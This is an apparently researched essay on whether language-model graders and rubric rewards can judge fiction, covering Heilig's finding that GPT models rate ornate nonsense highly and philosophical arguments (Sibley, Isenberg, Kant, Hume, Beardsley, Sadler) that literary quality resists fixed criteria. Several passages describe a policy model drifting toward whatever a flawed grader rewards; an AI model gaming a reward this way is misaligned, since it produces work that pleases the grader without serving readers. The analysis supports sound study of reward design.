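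The research had not yet gone through peer review, and the news report gives no average scores or numbers of trials. The comparison also somewhat favours the nonsense, because the plain text is barely a story and few readers would give it a high mark for literary quality. Preferring the nonsense to a plain passage by Orwell would have been a clearer mistake. There is some evidence that other graders respond differently. DeepSeek R1, for example, barely lowered its scores when Moëll simplified the vocabulary of famous passages.

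A lack of clear sense isn't always a fault in literature, either. In a Czech experiment, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), readers found that modern poems by people made no more sense than nonsense verse by people, though they recognised the nonsense verse as less serious. Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved in Heilig's research, doubted that people are so different from the models in this respect. He still thought the effect left AI systems open to exploitation where people rarely check them, such as when academic journals use language models to review submissions.

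Heilig also noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had read his earlier work and changed the model to recognise them. His published examples may instead have entered the training data with other text from the web. The news report includes no response from OpenAI. Either way, phrases that a model recognises are no longer a fair test of how it judges writing.

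### Did OpenAI train GPT-5 to please graders?

Heilig's conclusion about GPT-5's training is conjecture. He inferred it from what the model wrote and how models rated it, without evidence of which rewards OpenAI had used. The mechanism is plausible, since a model trained with a grader that scores ornate nonsense highly would learn to write it. But a model could write such prose and rate it highly for other reasons, such as its training texts or feedback from people who preferred writing that sounded literary.

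In *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, a user on OpenAI's developer forum blamed GPT-5's "light nonsense" on a simpler cause, a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable. Most of the problems seemed to go away when the user switched to GPT-5-chat with the temperature set to zero. But this changed both the model and the temperature, so we can't tell which mattered. Temperature also wouldn't easily explain why GPT models give nonsense high marks when grading.

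Not all readers find GPT-5's fiction nonsensical. In the study of 60 closely matched pairs, students modestly preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's, while the grader chose GPT-5's every time. This result fits Heilig's argument about graders better than the one about readers.

Graders differ in how much they favour machine prose. *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) compared two models, as graders, with human raters. GPT-4o tended to score model-written texts above human ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed more closely with the human raters, so the researchers used it for the rest of their study. Both models are now old, but any developer could make the same comparison before training a policy on a grader's scores.

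### Readers who prefer the machine's version

People can also prefer machine-written fiction to published work. The Cypriot newspaper Politis, in *Η πολυτέλεια της ανθρώπινης υπογραφής* ("The luxury of the human signature"), reports an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. They gave each of 1,682 Americans one story of about 1,000 words. Three of the stories were published work by people, and GPT-4 wrote three others with the same themes and some of the same narrative elements. The researchers told each reader who had written the story, but half the time this was false.

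Readers rated GPT-4's stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing. They also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. The experiment used only three pairs of stories, too few to support a general claim about fiction, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Still, the experiment makes it harder to treat readers' approval as a sure sign of literary merit.

*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) describes a similar result, in which readers preferred poems by language models because they were more straightforward and accessible than the human ones. Readers often took this preference as a sign that a person had written the poems. In the paper's own experiment, readers perceived model-written texts as kitschy. The two findings are compatible because readers can enjoy a text that seems kitschy to them.

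These readers liked the machine's poems because they were easy to understand, whereas Heilig found that GPT mistakenly gave high scores to phrases that hardly anyone could understand. A policy trained on such readers' votes would probably drift towards simple, agreeable writing, while one trained on GPT's scores would probably drift towards obscure writing.

Public disputes are weaker evidence than the experiments. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a metafictional story about AI and grief written by an unreleased model. The novelist Jeanette Winterson found it beautiful and moving, while other readers thought it overwritten. Altman had picked the story himself, and readers knew a model had written it, so their reactions are a poor guide to what they would have thought of it otherwise.

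In 2026, critics alleged that winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize had used AI in stories published by *Granta*. About a week into the dispute, Smith's essay *Error Message* still called the winners "allegedly AI-assisted". The title of an article listed in the *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* on Gwern's website describes one of the stories as "(very likely)" the work of AI. Neither is proof, and nobody has publicly established how much of any story a model wrote. If the allegations were true, they would show that experienced judges can admire AI-assisted prose when they don't know its source, but not that a rubric reward had produced that prose.

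### Newer models

OpenAI called GPT-5 its most capable writing collaborator yet at its release, according to Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT-5's creative writing features to the test*. The reviewer tried five prompts, including poems and stories that had to convey emotion without stating it, and got mixed results.

Heilig's 2026 tests stop at GPT-5.4, and the most recent frontier model in the blind human comparisons discussed here is GPT-5. OpenAI has since released several newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra (Willison, 2026). These may have lost GPT-5's habits or acquired others. Researchers would need to show readers unlabelled stories to find out, since the Villanova results suggest that a label alone can change a story's rating.

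## The argument that literary quality cannot be broken into criteria

A better grader or a better list of criteria could correct many of the faults described so far. An argument from the philosophy of art implies that one fault would remain however good the list became:

1. A rubric scores separate features of a work and combines the scores by a fixed rule.
2. Whether a feature is a merit depends on the rest of the work.
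3. Therefore no fixed list of features with fixed weights ranks works correctly.
4. Criteria in evaluative words, such as "authentic voice", can allow for the rest of the work, but people apply them by taste and not by rule. The grader still has to make the judgement that the rubric was supposed to spell out.

According to this argument, a rubric either misses literary quality or names it without defining it. No author makes the whole argument in this form. Its parts come from philosophers who wrote about poems and paintings, and from research on how universities mark student work.

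### Marking a work in parts

Some universities require teachers to mark with a fixed set of criteria. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) criticizes this practice for tasks without a single right answer, including essays, designs and creative works. He calls one common version "rate-weight-sum", which is the same weighted sum used in the simplest rubric reward.

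Teachers often depart from this procedure, in Sadler's account. They form an impression of the whole work as they read, and sometimes the total score does not match it. A piece may seem brilliant without being outstanding on every criterion, or seem mediocre despite doing well on all of them. Teachers commonly respond by changing the separate scores until the total matches their impression, so the completed rubric presents a judgement they reached without using it.

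Some of these mismatches arise because the list is incomplete. Published lists for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but in 1989 Sadler described a collection of more than 50 and said it could be longer. He proposes that a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or write an outstanding work that falls short on one of its criteria, or a work that is strong on all of them and still not very good.

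Adding up scores can also hide disagreement. If three criteria are each scored from 1 to 5, 19 of the 125 possible sets of scores add up to 9, and only one adds up to 15. Two teachers can agree on a total of 9 even when one admires the voice and the other the plot. Sadler thinks this accounts for some of the apparent agreement between markers.

He investigated these problems by talking with other academics, many of whom recognised them from their own marking, but he doesn't count how often they occur. His criticism also excludes holistic rubrics, which describe typical work at each grade. The teacher picks the description that fits best without scoring any criterion separately. The argument therefore applies to adding up separate scores, not to every written standard.

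### The same feature as a merit and a fault

In "Critical Communication" (1949), the philosopher Arnold Isenberg discusses a critic who praises El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz* by pointing out that the outline of the foreground figures rises and falls like a wave. Nobody believes that a wavy outline improves every painting, so the critic can't be relying on a general rule. According to Isenberg, the remark helps the viewer see something in this particular painting, and only seeing it can support the praise. He concludes that no purely descriptive statement about a work lets us say in advance that we will like the work better if the statement is true.

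Frank Sibley developed the best-known version of this idea in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), which separates two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can tell that a novel has many characters or is set in a manufacturing town. A reader also needs taste to tell that it is tightly knit or that its characters never come to life. By "taste", Sibley means an ability to notice things, not a personal preference.

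Qualities of the second kind depend on ordinary features, but Sibley argues that no list of ordinary features can guarantee them. He contrasts them with intelligence. Being good at chess can count only in favour of calling someone intelligent, and with enough evidence of this sort nobody could reasonably deny that they are. In art, the same feature can count for a quality in one work and against it in another. Regular metre and rhyme, for example, can make one poem powerful and another monotonous.

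Some features typically go with a quality, as slimness and pale colours go with delicacy, but Sibley points out that nearly the same features also go with being insipid or washed out. Similarly, in the two invented passages about a mother's death, discussed under style and voice, the same plain features produce restraint with a person behind it in one passage and may produce only flatness in the other.

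Sibley accepts that a description can rule out a quality. A painting entirely in pale pastels can't be garish, and by the same reasoning a story in which nobody speaks can't have lively dialogue. His argument therefore doesn't count against criteria that rule out certain faults or confirm that a story has the necessary materials.

Sibley's argument concerns whether a story is taut or moving, and doesn't show that being taut makes it better. He treats literary merit as a separate question, although he says he would reject criteria there too. He criticises Isenberg for failing to distinguish between a work's qualities, its merit and whether we like it, and calls Isenberg's claim about descriptive statements "highly questionable". A later essay, *Aesthetic and Non‐Aesthetic* (collected in 2001), separates verdicts on a work from judgements about its aesthetic qualities. The claim that merit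 depends on context therefore relies on Isenberg's argument as well as Sibley's, and Sibley doesn't fully accept Isenberg's.

### An order that no weights can produce

Suppose that readers rate four versions of a story out of ten. The versions differ only in whether they use understatement and whether they use ornate imagery. Each manner works well alone, but together they clash. (The ratings are invented.)

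| Version | Readers' rating | Closest weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 4.5 |
| Understatement only | 8 | 5.5 |
| Ornate imagery only | 7 | 4.5 |
| Both | 3 | 5.5 |

A rubric with fixed weights gives every version the same starting score c, then adds u for understatement and o for ornate imagery:

score = c + u × (1 if understated, otherwise 0) + o × (1 if ornate, otherwise 0)

Readers prefer the version with only understatement to the version with both. These versions differ only in ornate imagery, so o must be negative. But readers also prefer the version with only ornate imagery to the version with neither. These also differ only in ornate imagery, so o must be positive. Since o cannot be both, no pair of weights can put the four versions in the readers' order, whatever the starting score.

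The last column shows the weighted sum with the smallest total squared error. It starts at 4.5, adds 1 for understatement and adds nothing for ornate imagery, even though ornate imagery raises the rating of one version by five points and lowers the rating of another by five. The version with both ties for first place, but readers rate it 3.

One counterexample shows that a weighted sum can't reproduce every reasonable ranking, but a weighted sum can still work for some sets of stories. Without the version that has both features, a starting score of 2 and weights of 6 and 5 would match the readers exactly. How much the problem matters in practice depends on how often features change from merits to faults, which can't be learned from philosophy. Marco and colleagues' results on readers' tastes, described earlier, suggest that interactions between features matter for real stories.

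Research on expert judgement in other fields gives some support to simply adding up scores on separate criteria. Sadler notes that formulas have sometimes matched or beaten experts, and that equal or even random weights have sometimes worked almost as well as carefully calculated ones. In other cases, the experts did consistently better. Researchers can make these comparisons when there is an independent outcome to predict, such as the result of a medical test, but a story has no such outcome.

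Anyone who claims that a rubric ranks stories incorrectly needs a correct ranking to compare it with, usually a good reader's holistic judgement. A defender of rubrics could answer that the rubric is right and the reader is biased. Sadler admits that his discussion begs the question of what a "true" grade is. He prefers holistic judgement in principle because it can take more of the work into account, but he lists its known weaknesses. For example, markers drift towards leniency or severity over a long session, and a run of excellent essays lowers the grade of an average one that follows.

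### Words that only taste can apply

Replacing "uses understatement" with "uses a manner that suits the story" would help with the four versions only if the grader could already tell what suits the story. The evaluative criteria discussed under style have the same limitation.

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant argued that no rule can oblige anyone to find a thing beautiful. He imagined someone reading him a poem he didn't like and then citing famous critics to prove that it was good. Kant said he would sooner conclude that the critics' rules were false, or didn't apply to this poem, than let them decide for him. But he thought judgements of beauty were more than private. A person who calls a poem beautiful expects others to agree, even though no proof can make them.

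Sibley imagines a man without taste who tries to manage with rules. He could learn by careful observation which features usually go with delicacy, and he might often say the right thing. But a slight change in an object could make his calculations wrong without warning, and if someone wrongly told him that a thing was delicate and gave a false explanation, he would have no way to detect the error. Sibley says that such a man only guesses that an object is delicate and doesn't see that it is.

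Sibley argues that even a vast vocabulary for exact shades and shapes would not yield rules, because a quality depends on a unique combination of features. Sadler argues that some qualities that matter in marking have no established name, and that people may know others only through experience they can't put into words. A teacher can respond to such a quality in an essay but can't list it beforehand.

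Sadler's point that some qualities have no name is partly temporary, since critics do find new words. Sibley's point is more fundamental, because he thinks someone must still judge whether a word applies. Neither point shows that judging by taste is unreliable. If a grader has good taste, a criterion that relies on it may do no harm.

### Merits that always count

The philosopher Monroe Beardsley defended general criteria against arguments like these. In *Aesthetics* (1958), he proposed that critics' reasons ultimately rest on three criteria: unity, complexity, and the intensity of a work's qualities. More specific features, such as humour or ornate imagery, help some works and harm others because they affect these three differently. For example, a comic porter may increase the intensity of one tragedy but destroy the unity of another.

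On this view, a feature can change from a merit to a fault without any change in the basic standard. The four versions of the story illustrate this. Suppose that a critic scores them as follows (again with invented numbers):

| Version | Unity | Intensity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Understatement only | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ornate imagery only | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Both | 0 | 3 | 3 |

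A plain sum now equals the readers' ratings. Beardsley's reply therefore defeats the claim that no fixed list can rank works correctly, at least in this example. But its criteria require taste to apply, since "unified" is one of Sibley's examples of an aesthetic term. A grader who can't see that two manners clash won't know that the unity score should be 0.

In a 1983 essay on Beardsley, Sibley accepted part of the reply. He agreed that words such as "witty" and "elegant" name qualities that are merits when considered by themselves, but added that they can become faults in a particular work. *Rethinking Critical Communication* (2010) discusses the wider dispute between generalists, who think reasons in criticism depend on general principles, and particularists, who think they don't. Both sides can accept that "this story is elegant" is usually praise, but they disagree about whether a principle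 makes it so.

### Criteria for one prompt or one draft

Another reply is to replace the universal list of criteria with a rubric for each prompt, like those Zhao and colleagues generated for Writer-R1. Such a rubric can include criteria that would make no sense for other prompts. For a letter from a dying miser, for example, it can reward petty calculations that would spoil another story.

This deals with every reversal that the prompt settles, but a prompt settles only part of a story. The understated version, the ornate version and the version with both could all answer the same request, so the contradiction described above would still apply to the weights for that request. A more detailed prompt would help, but it would also leave fewer choices to the writer.

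The grader could instead draw its criteria from each draft. Sadler cites a 1968 proposal that markers should read without a list and let a work's important features "rise to the surface". He objects that teachers who promise students a fixed set of criteria can't fairly add others afterwards. That objection hardly applies to a language model in training, because nobody has promised it fixed criteria. Comparing drafts is a harder problem. If the grader judges one draft by its narrator and another by its ending, it needs a further standard to decide which is better, and that standard would again be a judgement of the whole.

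### Adding interactions to the formula

Interaction terms, which Huang and colleagues describe for Rubicon, accept that the value of a feature depends on other features and write the dependence into the formula. With U and O equal to 1 when a version has understatement and ornate imagery, the readers' ratings are exactly

rating = 2 + 6U + 5O − 10UO

The last term applies only when both features are present, which makes the total 2 + 6 + 5 − 10 = 3. This fully answers the numerical example by showing that the contradiction comes from simple addition, not from using numbers.

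The other rules Sadler considers would not have worked here. A conjunctive rule requires a minimum on every criterion, so it would rank the version with both features above all the others. A disjunctive rule requires a minimum on just one criterion, so it would rank that version level with the two good ones.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly as criteria are added. Sadler counts 15 possible pairs among six criteria and more than 40 larger combinations. RcRL's thirteen criteria have 78 pairs and 8,100 larger combinations. Most of these would probably have little effect on readers, but someone has to find out which ones matter. An interaction can also reverse. If a pompous undertaker describes his wife's funeral in ornate phrases and never admits that he misses her, ornament and understatement work together, and the 10-point penalty would be a mistake. A formula could handle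 this with a term for all three features, but another unusual narrator might require a different term.

Omitting one interaction can do more harm in training than in marking. If a policy's early drafts never combine the two manners, a trainer could fit weights of 6 and 5 with no error. The rubric would then give a draft with both manners 2 + 6 + 5 = 13, far more than any other draft, although readers would rate it 3. Once the policy produced such drafts, each update would make them more likely.

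### Criteria as directions for a reader

A grader can read the whole story, use the criteria as suggestions about what to notice, and give one verdict without adding up scores. The single-rating version that Gunjal and colleagues tried worked in a similar way.

This is close to how Sibley thinks critics work. They can't prove that a painting is delicate or that a poem is moving, but they can help someone else to see it. Among the methods he lists are:

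- pointing out ordinary features, such as a small figure that a viewer has missed;
- naming the quality itself;
- using metaphors and comparisons;
- imagining a change and asking how flat the result would be;
- repeating the point in different words.

A rubric can use several of these methods. An instruction such as "Check whether the narrator's account of the quarrel changes" directs the grader to a specific feature, and a pair of sample passages can show the difference between restraint and flatness. Sibley says that hearing the right word is sometimes enough to make people see a quality they had missed, so a rubric can help even when, as the complaint goes, it "merely names" a quality.

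The reply keeps the rubric but uses its criteria to guide the grader's attention rather than determine the verdict. The result then depends on whether the grader can notice what the criteria point to. Sibley accepts that pointing may fail, and that a critic may eventually decide the other person lacks the required sensitivity or experience. In the LongJudgeBench results described earlier, a rubric improved only one of the six graders on closely matched creative texts. The others may have been unable to use the rubric, or the rubric may have been poor.

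Sibley's argument shows that following rules isn't enough to judge literature. This doesn't rule out a language model as a judge, because a model doesn't learn to judge prose from a list of rules. Sibley says that people learn aesthetic words from examples and from the way others talk about them, and models also learn from a great deal of writing about books. A model might still resemble Sibley's man without taste, who has learned which features usually go with praise. To test this, researchers could edit stories in small ways that matter to readers, such as moving one ornate phrase into an understated passage, and see whether the model's verdict changes when readers' verdicts do.

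### Good judges without a list

If taste has to decide literary quality, we need to know whose taste counts. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume proposed the joint verdict of good critics, meaning people with good sense, delicate perception, practice in judging and comparing many works, and no prejudice. Their verdict gives the argument the standard of correctness it lacked, because a rubric that disagreed with them could be called wrong.

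Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one tastes leather in it and the other tastes iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. Hume compares the general rules of art to the key, because a critic can use them to convince a doubter. He thinks such rules exist and summarise what has pleased people in many countries and ages, so he is less hostile to criteria than Kant. With a new story, however, there may be nothing like the key to show who is right.

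Hume's proposal also leaves room for disagreement. He thought that a young man may prefer Ovid and an older one Horace or Tacitus, and that neither is at fault. A trainer who followed Hume would still have to choose among good critics. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* is more sceptical, arguing that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable, meaning they share no common measure, even in works of very similar kinds. If so, comparisons between works have no rational basis, which would count against pairwise graders as much as against rubrics.

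The Consensual Assessment Technique, on which the Torrance questions about short stories partly drew, relies on good judges instead of criteria. The psychologist Teresa Amabile set it out in 1982, and *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (Jeffries, 2012) reviews its use. Amabile saw no objective criteria for creativity that researchers could apply, so she defined a work as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. The judges know the field, receive no definition of creativity and rate the works relative to one another.

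Experts often agree well under these conditions, as Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) describe in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*. In separate research on student short fiction, the average ratings of experts and novices correlated at 0.71, but experts agreed with one another much more consistently than novices did. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries cite several studies which found that researchers' procedural choices affect how reliable the ratings are.

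Agreement of this kind shows that people can judge quality consistently without a written list of criteria, but not that such a list is impossible, since judges with similar training may share criteria they have never stated. Thompson, in *Criteria for Grading Student Writing Quality*, writes that English teachers can agree when they quickly sort student essays by general impression, but that researchers did not know which qualities the sorting depended on.

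The best evidence that readers judge writing inconsistently without criteria comes from *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961). The researchers asked 53 readers from six fields, including English teachers, scientists, lawyers and business executives, to grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale, and deliberately gave them no common standard. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. More than half of the variation in grades was random or came from the preferences of individual readers.

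With 53 readers, a few unusual grades are enough to cover most of a nine-point scale, so the spread of grades exaggerates the disagreement and the correlation is more informative. The correlation also helps reconcile this result with Amabile's method, which relies on a panel's combined ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if readers' grades correlate at 0.31, the average of nine readers' grades has a reliability of about 0.80, and the average of all 53 about 0.96. So a panel can rank works consistently even when any two members often disagree. Readers agreed far less on closely matched stories, which would need a panel much larger than nine.

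A reliable average score can still combine different standards. Diederich and colleagues found substantial agreement about the papers' general merit, along with five "schools of thought" that explained most of the systematic differences between readers. The earlier *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950) also found considerable agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, along with three weaker groupings that may have been due to chance. Both studies used student essays, and some students have trouble with basic skills, so readers could agree less about published fiction.

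Diederich's 1961 study gives a reason to use criteria even if they can't capture everything. When readers judge entirely by their own standards, much of a single grade depends on who read the paper. Diederich and his colleagues wanted to understand why readers disagreed so that judges could agree more closely in future. In *Paul B. Diederich?*, Haswell argues for reinterpreting the study in light of Diederich's other work, including his 1966 analytic scale for scoring student essays.
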